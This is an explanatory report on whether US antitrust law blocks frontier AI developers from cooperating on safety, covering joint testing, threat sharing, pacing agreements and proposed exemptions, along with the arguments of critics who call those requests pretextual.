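The 2000 guidelines described how the agencies would analyze a joint project. If competitors combined their work in a way that made them more efficient, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to any restriction reasonably necessary to the project, including some that might otherwise be illegal per se. One safety zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

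Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped frontier developers much. A pause would fit them especially badly, because it works best when every leading developer joins, which leaves few or no independent efforts.

When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they said the document did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. The two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The FTC announcement gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor as examples of subjects new guidance might cover. It did not mention AI safety, but Felstead reports that several comments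 sent to the agencies did.

The Justice Department gave companies reasons for both hope and caution that spring. *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (Eichelberger, 2026) reported that in March Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, said the government wanted to improve its guidance on collaborations. In April he said he also wanted to make sure that companies' information sharing and collaboration did not break the law, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

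Assefi left at the end of June, and the division still had no permanent head in late November. Skadden reports that Stanley Woodward was leading it while Adam Candeub, the president's nominee, awaited a full Senate vote. Mondaq cites September reports that the department was considering updated guidance that could cover safety cooperation.

The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by late November 2026. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts who were still asking for guidance. One wanted "prompt (!)" answers for companies that request a business review letter or an advisory opinion.

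The gap probably makes lawyers more cautious, but it cannot be the origin of the developers' complaint, because Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in June 2023, when the old guidelines were still in force. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, after the agencies had withdrawn the guidelines. This one joint exercise shows that two leading developers could cooperate without the guidelines, though there might have been more exercises if the agencies had kept them.

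New guidelines might also do little to help developers agree on a pause. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a pausing arrangement could be judged under the rule of reason. Abbott wants safe harbors for AI research, common standards and safety testing, but he would exclude naked agreements on output. If the agencies followed Abbott's advice, developers would be more certain about joint testing, but their lawyers would have another reason to reject a pacing agreement.

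### The evidence that cooperation was lost

In the conclusion of his paper, Felstead says that frontier developers are avoiding deep cooperation with competitors because they fear legal, financial and reputational harm. He has much less evidence for this claim about companies' behavior than for his analysis of the law. Legal uncertainty gives a company a reason not to cooperate, but the company might not have cooperated even without it.

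The most concrete example in Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) is the 2025 testing exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic. Felstead suggests that the companies limited it to released models "potentially" because they feared that regulators would object to work on unreleased ones. That is possible, but they might also have wanted to keep their next products secret from each other.

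The same difficulty affects almost any evidence about which projects developers choose. Antitrust risk is greatest for release dates, unreleased models and limits on development, where companies also have the most to lose commercially by cooperating. If developers share data about attacks but not their plans, their lawyers may have stopped them from sharing the plans, or they may never have wanted to.

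Felstead attributes his main example of a failed pause to distrust among developers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. He could add that a binding agreement might have given them this confidence and that antitrust law made such an agreement dangerous. But he does not identify any developers who tried to negotiate one.

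A request for a business review letter would be better evidence that a company wanted to cooperate. The Justice Department generally replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. In his 2025 paper, Felstead wrote that frontier developers had not yet used this procedure, although the law allowed them to. He suggested that they might fear a refusal to say, which would leave them less certain and worried about an investigation.

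That is a reasonable explanation for not asking about a pacing agreement, since the department could well say it would sue. It is less convincing for milder projects such as joint testing, because Felstead thinks most of them would perhaps survive a challenge. Work on unreleased models falls in between, because Felstead thinks it may face greater antitrust uncertainty.

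## The case that existing law already allows it

Felstead concedes that courts would perhaps allow most joint testing and incident sharing. Some antitrust specialists go further and think developers greatly overestimate their legal risk. This view is compatible with developers acting in good faith, because a company can sincerely misjudge the law.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said in a September 2026 podcast interview that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq.

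### Safety work that restrains nobody

Section 1 forbids restraints of trade, so an arrangement that restrains nobody doesn't violate it. If Anthropic discovered that criminals had a new way around its safeguards and described it to Google, both companies could still train, price and sell whatever they liked. OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for his company's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

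Kanter held much the same view before the waiver debate began. In 2024 the New York Times asked him whether media outlets could work together to suppress misinformation. He called it a thorny issue, but said the law did not prohibit "efforts to improve safety" in the right circumstances and that such efforts need not come "at the expense of competition", according to Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024).

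The word "legitimate" is vague, though. Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and Mondaq reads him as approving of threat sharing but opposing an exemption that might protect a cartel. Whether companies need to coordinate is a question about technology and business more than about law. Anthropic disagrees with Kanter on this because it thinks a developer that stops alone mostly lets someone else take the lead.

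Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, argued instead that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI has no exemption from them. On this view, each developer already has a legal duty to make its own product safe and doesn't need a rival's promise first. That is a reason to think an agreement is unnecessary, but it leaves open whether one would be legal. The argument is also weaker for the worst dangers, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late and the company might be unable to pay.

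### Designing cooperation to stay within the law

In 2021, Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation, looking for the competition problem in each and suggesting ways to reduce it. Some were nearer-term work that builds trust, such as exchanging information and setting standards. Others were promises that would matter only once AI was far more advanced, including OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival and a "windfall clause", under which companies would commit in advance to share extraordinary profits. Hua and Belfield thought that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns.

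They were writing about European Union law, which offers companies two ways to stay legal. They can design an agreement that does not restrict competition, so that it falls outside Article 101(1) of the EU's governing treaty, the counterpart of Section 1. Or they can rely on Article 101(3), which allows a restrictive agreement if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
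- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not gain the power to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

US law has no equivalent list, and courts applying the rule of reason count only benefits to competition. Hua and Belfield's optimism therefore applies best there to projects that don't restrict competition. Even in Europe, a pause joined by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last condition. Hua and Belfield acknowledged that legal uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating, since EU fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

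Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, made this argument for US law ten days after Amodei's essay. Miller described four existing paths to coordination on safety, which offer different degrees of protection and government oversight. Mondaq advises companies to define the project narrowly, limit the sensitive information they exchange, keep making their own decisions, and check whether the project would shut anyone out of the market. Developers can follow all of this advice when they test one another's models, but they cannot fully follow it in a pacing agreement, because such an agreement is meant to replace independent decisions about development with a joint one.

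### Ancillary restraints in an AI project

Some useful projects do need restrictions, which the companies would defend as ancillary restraints. Such a restriction must be reasonably necessary to the project. It must also be secondary to the project's main purpose and proportionate to it, as the French technology site Clubic explains.

Suppose two developers set up a joint program to test whether their unreleased models can break into computer networks. They agree to keep the results confidential and to bar the testers from working on competing products for six months. They also agree that neither will release a model during the three weeks the program spends testing it.

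The three-week wait delays a product, but a court could easily see why the program needs it. Testing a model before release has little point if the developer releases it before the test is finished. The wait also applies only to the model being tested and ends when the test does.

Suppose the developers also agree that if one developer's model fails, the other must hold back any similar model until both pass. The testing would work without this rule. The rule's most obvious effect is to stop the developer whose model passed from getting ahead, so a plaintiff would argue that this was the real purpose of the deal.

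The developers could reply that neither would submit a model for testing if a failure meant losing customers to the other, so the joint hold is needed to persuade both to take part. A judge might accept this if the program was plainly valuable and the companies had tried to run it without the hold. But almost any group of competitors could say they would cooperate more readily if they stopped competing, so the judge would want better evidence than the companies' word.

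### Whether a delay can increase output

Of these specialists, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, goes furthest. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements increase output and promote competition when they prevent a catastrophic risk, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects such agreements.

In Lawrence's view, the doctrine would bring the agreement under the rule of reason, where the developers could argue that the market would produce more over time. They would avoid the mistake the engineers made in *Professional Engineers*, because they would not be asking a court to prefer safety to competition.

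A simple example shows how that could be true. Suppose developers would sell 100 units of AI services a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all, but there is a 10% chance of an early disaster that ends all sales. Their expected sales are 900. A six-month pause would lower the ten-year total by 50 units, to 950. Expected sales would rise to 931 if the pause also cut the chance of disaster to 2%, but fall to 874 if it cut the chance only to 8%.

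So the case depends on how much a particular pause would reduce the risk, and developers would struggle to prove that in court. They could more easily prove a smaller claim, such as that customers buy more from an industry with fewer accidents. Lawrence's argument also gives no direct weight to disaster victims who were never the companies' customers, though protecting them is the main reason most people would want to prevent a disaster.

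A judge might also think the argument would justify too many agreements. Companies in other industries could say that an accident would ruin their market, so they should be allowed to agree to produce less. Developers would have to show why their danger was different, and why each company's wish to avoid ruin was not enough to make it careful.

### What the agencies cleared in 2014

The strongest official support for this side is the statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014, the year after President Obama ordered the creation of voluntary cybersecurity partnerships. The agencies wrote that some companies hesitated to share threat information, especially with competitors, because advisers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. They replied that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

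They based this on the kind of information being shared. A company that shares the signature of a piece of malware, or a defense against it, passes on technical details that help others protect their networks. A rival can learn little from those details about the company's prices, output or business plans.

The same reasoning applies to much AI safety work. Developers could describe to each other a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards, or a pattern of questions typical of someone trying to build a weapon, without revealing what they plan to sell. Brookings wanted the agencies to say that they both allow and expect such collaboration. A Mondaq article also describes the statement as a useful model, but questions whether it settles anything about the pace of development, new models' capabilities or release timing.

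The 2014 statement can support both sides. The agencies thought the law had allowed this sharing all along, which suggests that companies and their advisers had been too cautious. But the agencies also thought the caution was widespread enough to need an official answer, and in 2015 Congress included an antitrust exemption in a cybersecurity law.

### Woodward's offer and what followed

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei published his essay, Stanley Woodward said at an event in New York that the Trump administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover threats from AI. He also offered a meeting to anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern. According to Perfil, Woodward said no company had asked for one. Five days is a short time for rivals to agree on a proposal, so the lack of requests is only weak evidence that they did not want his help.

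Over the following weeks, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported on October 7 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Regulators could not have granted it because, as Mondaq explains, an agency can interpret an exemption that Congress has written but cannot create a new one.

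No developer has announced that it asked the Justice Department about a specific project, such as sharing threat data or joint testing. The companies' request for a broad exemption suggests that they cared more about a slowdown than about such projects, or that they feared lawsuits from other plaintiffs more than from federal enforcers.

On December 3, the department issued a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls on AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). According to the memo, unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Smalley mentions nothing in it about cooperation between competitors, and the agencies do not appear to have updated the 2014 statement by that date.

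Woodward's attitude makes a federal case against safety talks less likely while he is in charge. Sources told CBS News (*You can't put a company in jail*) that he strongly opposes prosecuting corporations. In October he encouraged some of the Antitrust Division's lawyers to take temporary posts in a new fraud division. More generally, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says enforcers are increasingly willing to settle.

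A company's lawyers cannot rely on this for long. Candeub, the nominee to lead the division, may disagree. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a criminal case, which is long enough for another administration to take office. The FTC can also investigate, and its chair is openly suspicious of the companies. Clubic notes that an investigation into business conduct has no fixed deadline and can require millions of pages of documents, even if the government finds nothing wrong.

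### The Chamber of Commerce panel

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It offered two positions. One was that existing principles are enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a naked restraint, so no exemption is needed. The other was that these agreements carry an obvious legal risk whatever the motive, so an exemption or guidance would help.

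Most respondents rejected an exemption, and many welcomed guidance. Their answers were anonymous and the Chamber chose the panel, so the results show a range of expert views but cannot show how common each view is among antitrust lawyers.

The respondents opposed an exemption for quite different reasons. One thought the real question was how to make AI safe, and wanted the government to regulate it in advance. Another admitted that the lack of an exemption could discourage useful cooperation but did not want to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions", and suggested a standards organization instead. A third pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. One who favored business review letters wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

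The respondent who thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out balancing safety against competition chose the second position, but only in the form of guidance. Another would accept either an exemption or guidance, and thought that any explicit coordination without either risked a slippery slope.

The panel's answers should reassure developers less than the phrase "no exemption needed" suggests. An expert could choose the first position because they believe existing law can identify and stop an illegal slowdown. Support for current law therefore does not necessarily mean that an expert expects a pacing agreement to survive in court.

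### Threat data or a slowdown?

The claim that existing law already allows safety cooperation is strongest for sharing technical threat data. Kanter, Woodward and the 2014 statement all support it. The main legal danger comes if companies then act together, for example by agreeing to cut off the same suspicious customers, because a joint refusal to deal raises problems that sharing a warning does not.

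Even here, officials have not always sounded reassuring. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, declined to comment specifically on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies copying their models. He told Semafor that it was "certainly something that we monitor". A careful lawyer might think the sharing is legal and still want a clearer answer than that. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* contends that American companies are not collaborating to stop the copying, and proposes a legislative fix.

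The case for joint testing is nearly as strong. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, told the agencies in 2026 that coordination on safety testing and standards is often good for competition. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for guidance on safety and security collaboration. People who worry more about the legal risk want similar guidance. Lawfare has proposed that the agencies signal they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two sides are close on joint testing, except perhaps on tests of unreleased models.

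The antitrust risk of a common safety standard depends largely on whether companies agree on a minimum or a maximum. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, warns that developers could face a case if they agreed *not* to adopt safety measures. Clubic cites his warning alongside a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The carmakers paid about $1 billion in fines. AI developers would face less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum level of protection and left each company free to exceed it.

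Antitrust law also did not stop engineers from setting safety rules together. The Supreme Court struck down their profession's ban on competitive bidding, but Brookings still cites the engineers' code of ethics, which puts public safety first, as a model of enforceable standards.

The 2014 statement gives little support for sharing release plans. The agencies were reassured because threat data is very different from information about future output and business plans, and a release schedule falls into the second category. Developers could perhaps share a release date with an independent tester who needs it to schedule work, but they would find it harder to explain why their competitors needed it too.

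Most of these specialists do not claim that a pacing agreement is legal. Kanter defended threat sharing and similar work, and Woodward discussed guidance modeled on cybersecurity. Miller says there is more room for "collective safety work", which does not by itself cover joint limits on development. Lawrence's argument could cover some pauses, but it depends on a prediction of catastrophe that developers would have to support with evidence.

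El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) similarly distinguishes sharing warnings or test methods from agreeing on delays or caps on computing power. It suggests that if the industry separated the two precisely, it probably would not need special treatment. That may be right, but mainly because the argument leaves out the slowdown that Amodei wanted help with.

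John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers have hurt their own case by how they described their aim. According to Clubic, he says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. The companies could have emphasized shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect. Instead, they called for a slower pace, which presented the reduction in output as the goal and made it harder to defend as an ancillary restraint.

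Better wording would help only if it accurately described what the companies were doing. If developers designed a testing protocol and some models took longer to pass, Bergmayer's framing would be accurate and useful. But if they first chose how much to slow down and then wrote a protocol to produce that delay, a plaintiff could use their internal messages to show it.

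## The case that antitrust is an excuse

Other critics think developers' interests explain more than their legal fears do. These critics make two accusations, and evidence for one can count against the other. The first is that developers would rather not slow down and blame antitrust law for their inaction. The second is that developers want an antitrust exemption because it would be profitable, and talk about safety to get it.

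The accusations imply different behavior. A company that only needs an excuse is better off if the government refuses, so it would ask vaguely and not follow up. A company that wants the profits would lobby hard for the broadest exemption it could get. One company could hardly do both over the same request, but two companies might make the same public argument for opposite reasons.

### "Go ahead"

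David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made both accusations the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post on X. He told Amodei and Altman that he would support them if they slowed down, but they should stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He wrote that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and that they claimed their lead was growing.

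Sacks also thought developers had a financial reason to slow down. A developer whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge product-liability claims, and customers already avoided models that behaved unpredictably. If he is right, neither company needs a promise from the other before it slows down.

This is a good answer to anyone who says antitrust law stops a company from slowing down, because Section 1 does not apply to a decision a company makes alone. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, who wanted help with joint limits. Even in a duopoly, a company that slows down alone can lose its place to the other. Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". Such an agreement between the two leading sellers looks like a limit on output, which a presidential adviser cannot authorize, so following his advice literally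 would expose them to the legal danger he accused them of inventing.

Sacks proposed a test of the companies' sincerity. If they went ahead, they would earn goodwill, and if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Anthropic went ahead on November 30, when it announced the delay to its next flagship model. By Sacks's standard, that counts in its favor. It also shows that Anthropic could take this step without a waiver, so antitrust law cannot explain why it did not do so in September.

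Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column, similarly argues that the companies could slow down "anytime they want" and would rather slow down their competitors. It grants that their fears "may be sincere", but a company can be honest about the danger and still mislead people about what stops it from acting.

### Digging a moat

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, made the second accusation on September 15 at Georgetown University. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. When companies ask for many regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq quotes a shorter version of the remark,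 "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

Ferguson's worry about combining an antitrust exemption with testing rules is economically sound. The exemption alone would let the leading developers agree to slow down, but a newcomer could then catch up and take their customers. Expensive testing rules would protect the leaders by making it harder for a newcomer to start.

Amodei asked for both in his September essay, which fits Ferguson's description. OpenAI's position that month fits less well, because the company supported federal rules but said it needed no waiver for its safety talks. Ferguson offered no internal documents or other direct evidence of motive. He inferred motive from what the companies were asking for, which is a reasonable basis for an enforcer to investigate but falls well short of proof.

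Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the waiver the "latest in a string of recent efforts by Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape AI regulation, The Indian Express reports. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and offer their own way to structure AI safety talks, which implies that the talks can go ahead without an exemption.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, is less certain that the companies are being dishonest. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she groups the antitrust request with others, including calls for a special AI regulator and a federal law overriding state rules, and gives three explanations for them. The first is habit. Many AI executives and investors come from internet companies that operated for decades under Section 230, a US law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The second is that people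 who are good at forecasting catastrophes may know little about law. The third is money, since "immunity from existing law is potentially worth trillions of dollars".

Only the third explanation is an accusation of pretext. The second describes an honest mistake, and someone used to legal immunity may sincerely think a new technology needs its own rules. Teachout herself calls the companies "opportunistic or ignorant or both". She also argues that companies do not need to collude to share safety information. That may be true of attack data and test results, but her argument does not cover a joint slowdown.

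If Ferguson is right that companies want an antitrust exemption for profit, the law is probably preventing an agreement they want to make. A company would pay lobbyists for an exemption only if it expected the law to stop something it wanted to do. This is evidence against the view that antitrust law makes no difference, though Ferguson would add that the public is better off without the agreement.

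### Did anyone ask the Justice Department?

If developers complain about legal uncertainty but never ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, their complaint becomes less believable.

*US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that when Stanley Woodward offered frontier developers a meeting, he said officials "have not had any outreach from companies". Anthropic had publicly called for a waiver without first speaking to the official in charge of federal antitrust prosecutions. That looks careless if the aim was quick approval for a safety project. It makes more sense if Amodei mainly wanted to start a public debate, though that would not make him insincere.

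The lack of a request means different things for different companies. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks, so it had little reason to ask for a letter. It might not have qualified for one anyway, because the department reviews only proposed conduct and the talks had been going on for several weeks. The companies could still have asked about a next step, such as testing one another's unreleased models.

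Anthropic has more to explain, because it had been asking for antitrust clarity since 2023. Its best reply is that a review letter cannot stop a private lawsuit. Mondaq warns that "aggressive private litigants" might try to punish AI companies even for safety measures that regulators accept.

This reply depends on what kind of waiver Amodei had in mind. He wrote that the government would need to "issue" one, which sounds like something officials could do without Congress. But such a waiver, like a review letter, would not stop private plaintiffs, so it would give Anthropic little more protection than the letter would. If he wanted protection from private plaintiffs too, he needed a statute, which he could not have gotten from a meeting with Woodward. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by saying which kind of waiver it wanted.

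Asking also has a practical drawback. The department normally publishes the request along with its answer, so a company would be showing customers and competitors a plan that might be refused. No developer has announced a request, but one could be pending without outsiders knowing, because the department normally doesn't publish a request until it answers.

Koenig reported that by early October AI companies were seeking a broad antitrust exemption. This counts against the idea that antitrust is only an excuse for inaction, since a company that needed the excuse would not try to remove it. It fits the profit accusation better, though a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would also seek an exemption. Koenig's opening sentence does not name the companies, so the report is not evidence against any particular one.

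A narrower option was already before Congress. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the Banks–Schiff proposal to the annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable. If a developer rejected the proposal's strict purpose test and held out for a looser exemption, critics would have much better evidence that antitrust is an excuse.

### Lobbying together for a law

Developers can also legally ask the government to order a joint slowdown instead of agreeing to one themselves. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects competitors who lobby together, even if the law they want would hurt their rivals.

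In the first case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies sued a group of railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would restrict trucking. The railroads had hired a public relations firm, which made some of the material look as if it came from independent groups. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads anyway. It reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business and not politics, and that people must be free to tell their government what they want.

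In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union and large coal companies had urged the labor secretary to set a higher minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal agency. Smaller companies said the purpose was to drive them out of business. The Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials were legal "even though intended to eliminate competition".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can meet, draft a bill that limits the pace of AI development, and lobby for it together. They can also lobby together for an antitrust exemption. Their motive does not matter unless the lobbying is a sham, meaning they use the process itself to harass a competitor and do not care about the result.

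The protection has limits that matter for AI:

- It does not cover lobbying a private body in the same way. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel conduit makers packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Court refused them immunity, although many governments routinely adopted the code as law. AI developers who write safety standards through an industry group run a similar risk.
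- It does not cover a boycott meant to force the government to act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court condemned this under the per se rule. Developers therefore cannot agree to stop releasing models until Congress passes the law they want.
- It does not cover a side deal made at a lobbying meeting. If executives discuss a bill and then settle their release dates over lunch, only the discussion of the bill has protection.

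The doctrine gives outsiders a way to test the first accusation. Supporting a binding law carries little antitrust risk, so a developer that sincerely wants a joint slowdown but fears antitrust law has good reason to do it. A developer that cites antitrust and also fights binding laws appears not to want a slowdown. The test is less useful for the second accusation, because Ferguson and others treat support for regulation as part of the scheme.

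### The developers' records on binding law

A company's position on two state measures shows its attitude to binding rules in general, since neither measure orders a slowdown. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safety plans and a shutdown method for the largest models, those costing more than $100 million to train. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers over serious harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

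Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support. In July 2024 it asked for changes, including less enforcement before harm occurred and more reliance on holding developers responsible afterwards. After legislators accepted some of them, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticized the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, partly because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic supported the law after Hochul signed an amended version. It also endorsed California's SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, before the legislature passed it.

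Anthropic went further in 2026. Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, and in November he set out a plan for a possible wait before new models help build their successors. The wait comes closest to passing the test, because it would slow development by law.

OpenAI's position changed more. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 the next year, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation. OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act once it was signed. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors. Brockman gave the money personally, so his funding is imperfect evidence of the company's position.

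By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for binding rules. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from Malone News, a newsletter hostile to the industry's proposals, reports that Lehane published an essay on September 9 calling for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsing four California bills. Asianet Newsable reports that six days later he said OpenAI supported a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He was also open to a plan from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. The July attack on Hugging Face may have changed minds at OpenAI, or it may have persuaded the company that regulation was coming and it should help write it.

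Google and Meta objected to SB 1047. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta founded with IBM, called the RAISE Act unworkable. Google later endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill, which would permit safety cooperation without requiring it. Of all the developers, Google has come closest to accepting legal protection while resisting legal duties. But its objection was to one state bill two years earlier, and its public comment on Banks–Schiff was about threat data and standards, not a slowdown.

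Elon Musk's record is harder to interpret. He said California should probably pass SB 1047, although it would have applied to his own company's largest models. In 2023 he also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, weeks after incorporating xAI to compete with companies covered by the proposed pause.

The first accusation is most often made against Anthropic, which made the most prominent complaint about antitrust law, but it is weakest against that company. Anthropic has supported binding rules more consistently than the other companies, which is hard to reconcile with using antitrust as an excuse for inaction. Meta has resisted the state measures, but it has not blamed antitrust for its unwillingness to slow down.

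### Could Anthropic profit and still mean it?

The second accusation is harder to dismiss, because commercial motives could also explain the record that helps Anthropic answer the first. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article published before the waiver request, argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants. It compares his proposal to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

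A law's effect on competitors depends largely on how it is written. SB 1047's cost threshold would have spared most startups, and a national law could do the same. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), another opinion column, identifies Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because of its open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it can pay for audits. Its open models would be a harder problem, because a developer cannot easily recall one that later proves dangerous. A rule against releasing such models would help Anthropic commercially, but there is also a real safety argument for it.

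The column's best point is that Amodei's September essay asked for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. Teachout wants stronger liability too, and thinks it would make investors refuse to fund the most dangerous products. A developer that accepted more liability along with new rules would be harder to accuse of seeking protection from competitors. Anthropic has a partial defense, since it had asked California to change SB 1047 to rely more on holding developers liable after a disaster.

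Amodei's long campaign is also some evidence that he is sincere. The American Conservative, which calls his plan a cartel, notes that he asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023. Anthropic was much smaller then and had far less of a lead to protect. If his position had followed his company's interests, it would probably have changed more as Anthropic grew. But strict rules could have helped Anthropic even in 2023, by drawing attention to its reputation for caution.

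A company can also profit from a rule because the rule works. Malone News uses the history of American meat inspection as a warning about regulatory capture. Large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to European countries that distrusted American meat. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and they persuaded Congress to keep funding it from the Treasury. The packers acted in their own interest, but they also needed inspections good enough to satisfy foreign governments. Anthropic could similarly want tests that reassure its customers and are expensive for its competitors.

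Asking for the waiver also had a downside for Anthropic. Within three days the head of the FTC had called such requests suspicious, and within a week four subscribers had sued. Amodei had some reason to expect trouble. In April, the Justice Department's Omeed Assefi told Semafor that his staff talked about AI companies' collaboration "every single day". According to AI Central, an article that month in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, argued that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might violate Section 1. Glasswing is a group of organizations that use an Anthropic model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure.

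Glasswing also counts against Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic set it up without an antitrust exemption, so legal risk does not stop the company from organizing security work it wants to do. Glasswing also has commercial value, because its members get access to a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. A joint slowdown would carry more legal risk, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether legal concerns or commercial interests explain why Anthropic treats them differently.

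Most of the critics have commercial or political interests. Gomez's company competes with the developers that would use the exemption. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies, and he works for a president who opposes strict AI regulation. Ferguson said that the same president would set the government's AI policy. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but if such an interest is enough to discredit Amodei, it also discredits most of his accusers. Teachout has no obvious commercial stake, and she is the one critic who allows that the companies may simply not understand the law.

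## How far private lawsuits and treble damages deter

Approval from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing, and four sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared. A developer's lawyers therefore have to estimate how much a private case could cost and how likely the company would be to lose it.

### What a private plaintiff can win

Section 4 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 law that supplements the Sherman Act, lets anyone sue if an antitrust violation has injured their "business or property". A successful plaintiff recovers treble damages (three times the proven loss) plus a reasonable attorney's fee. A defendant that wins normally still pays its own lawyers. Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue.

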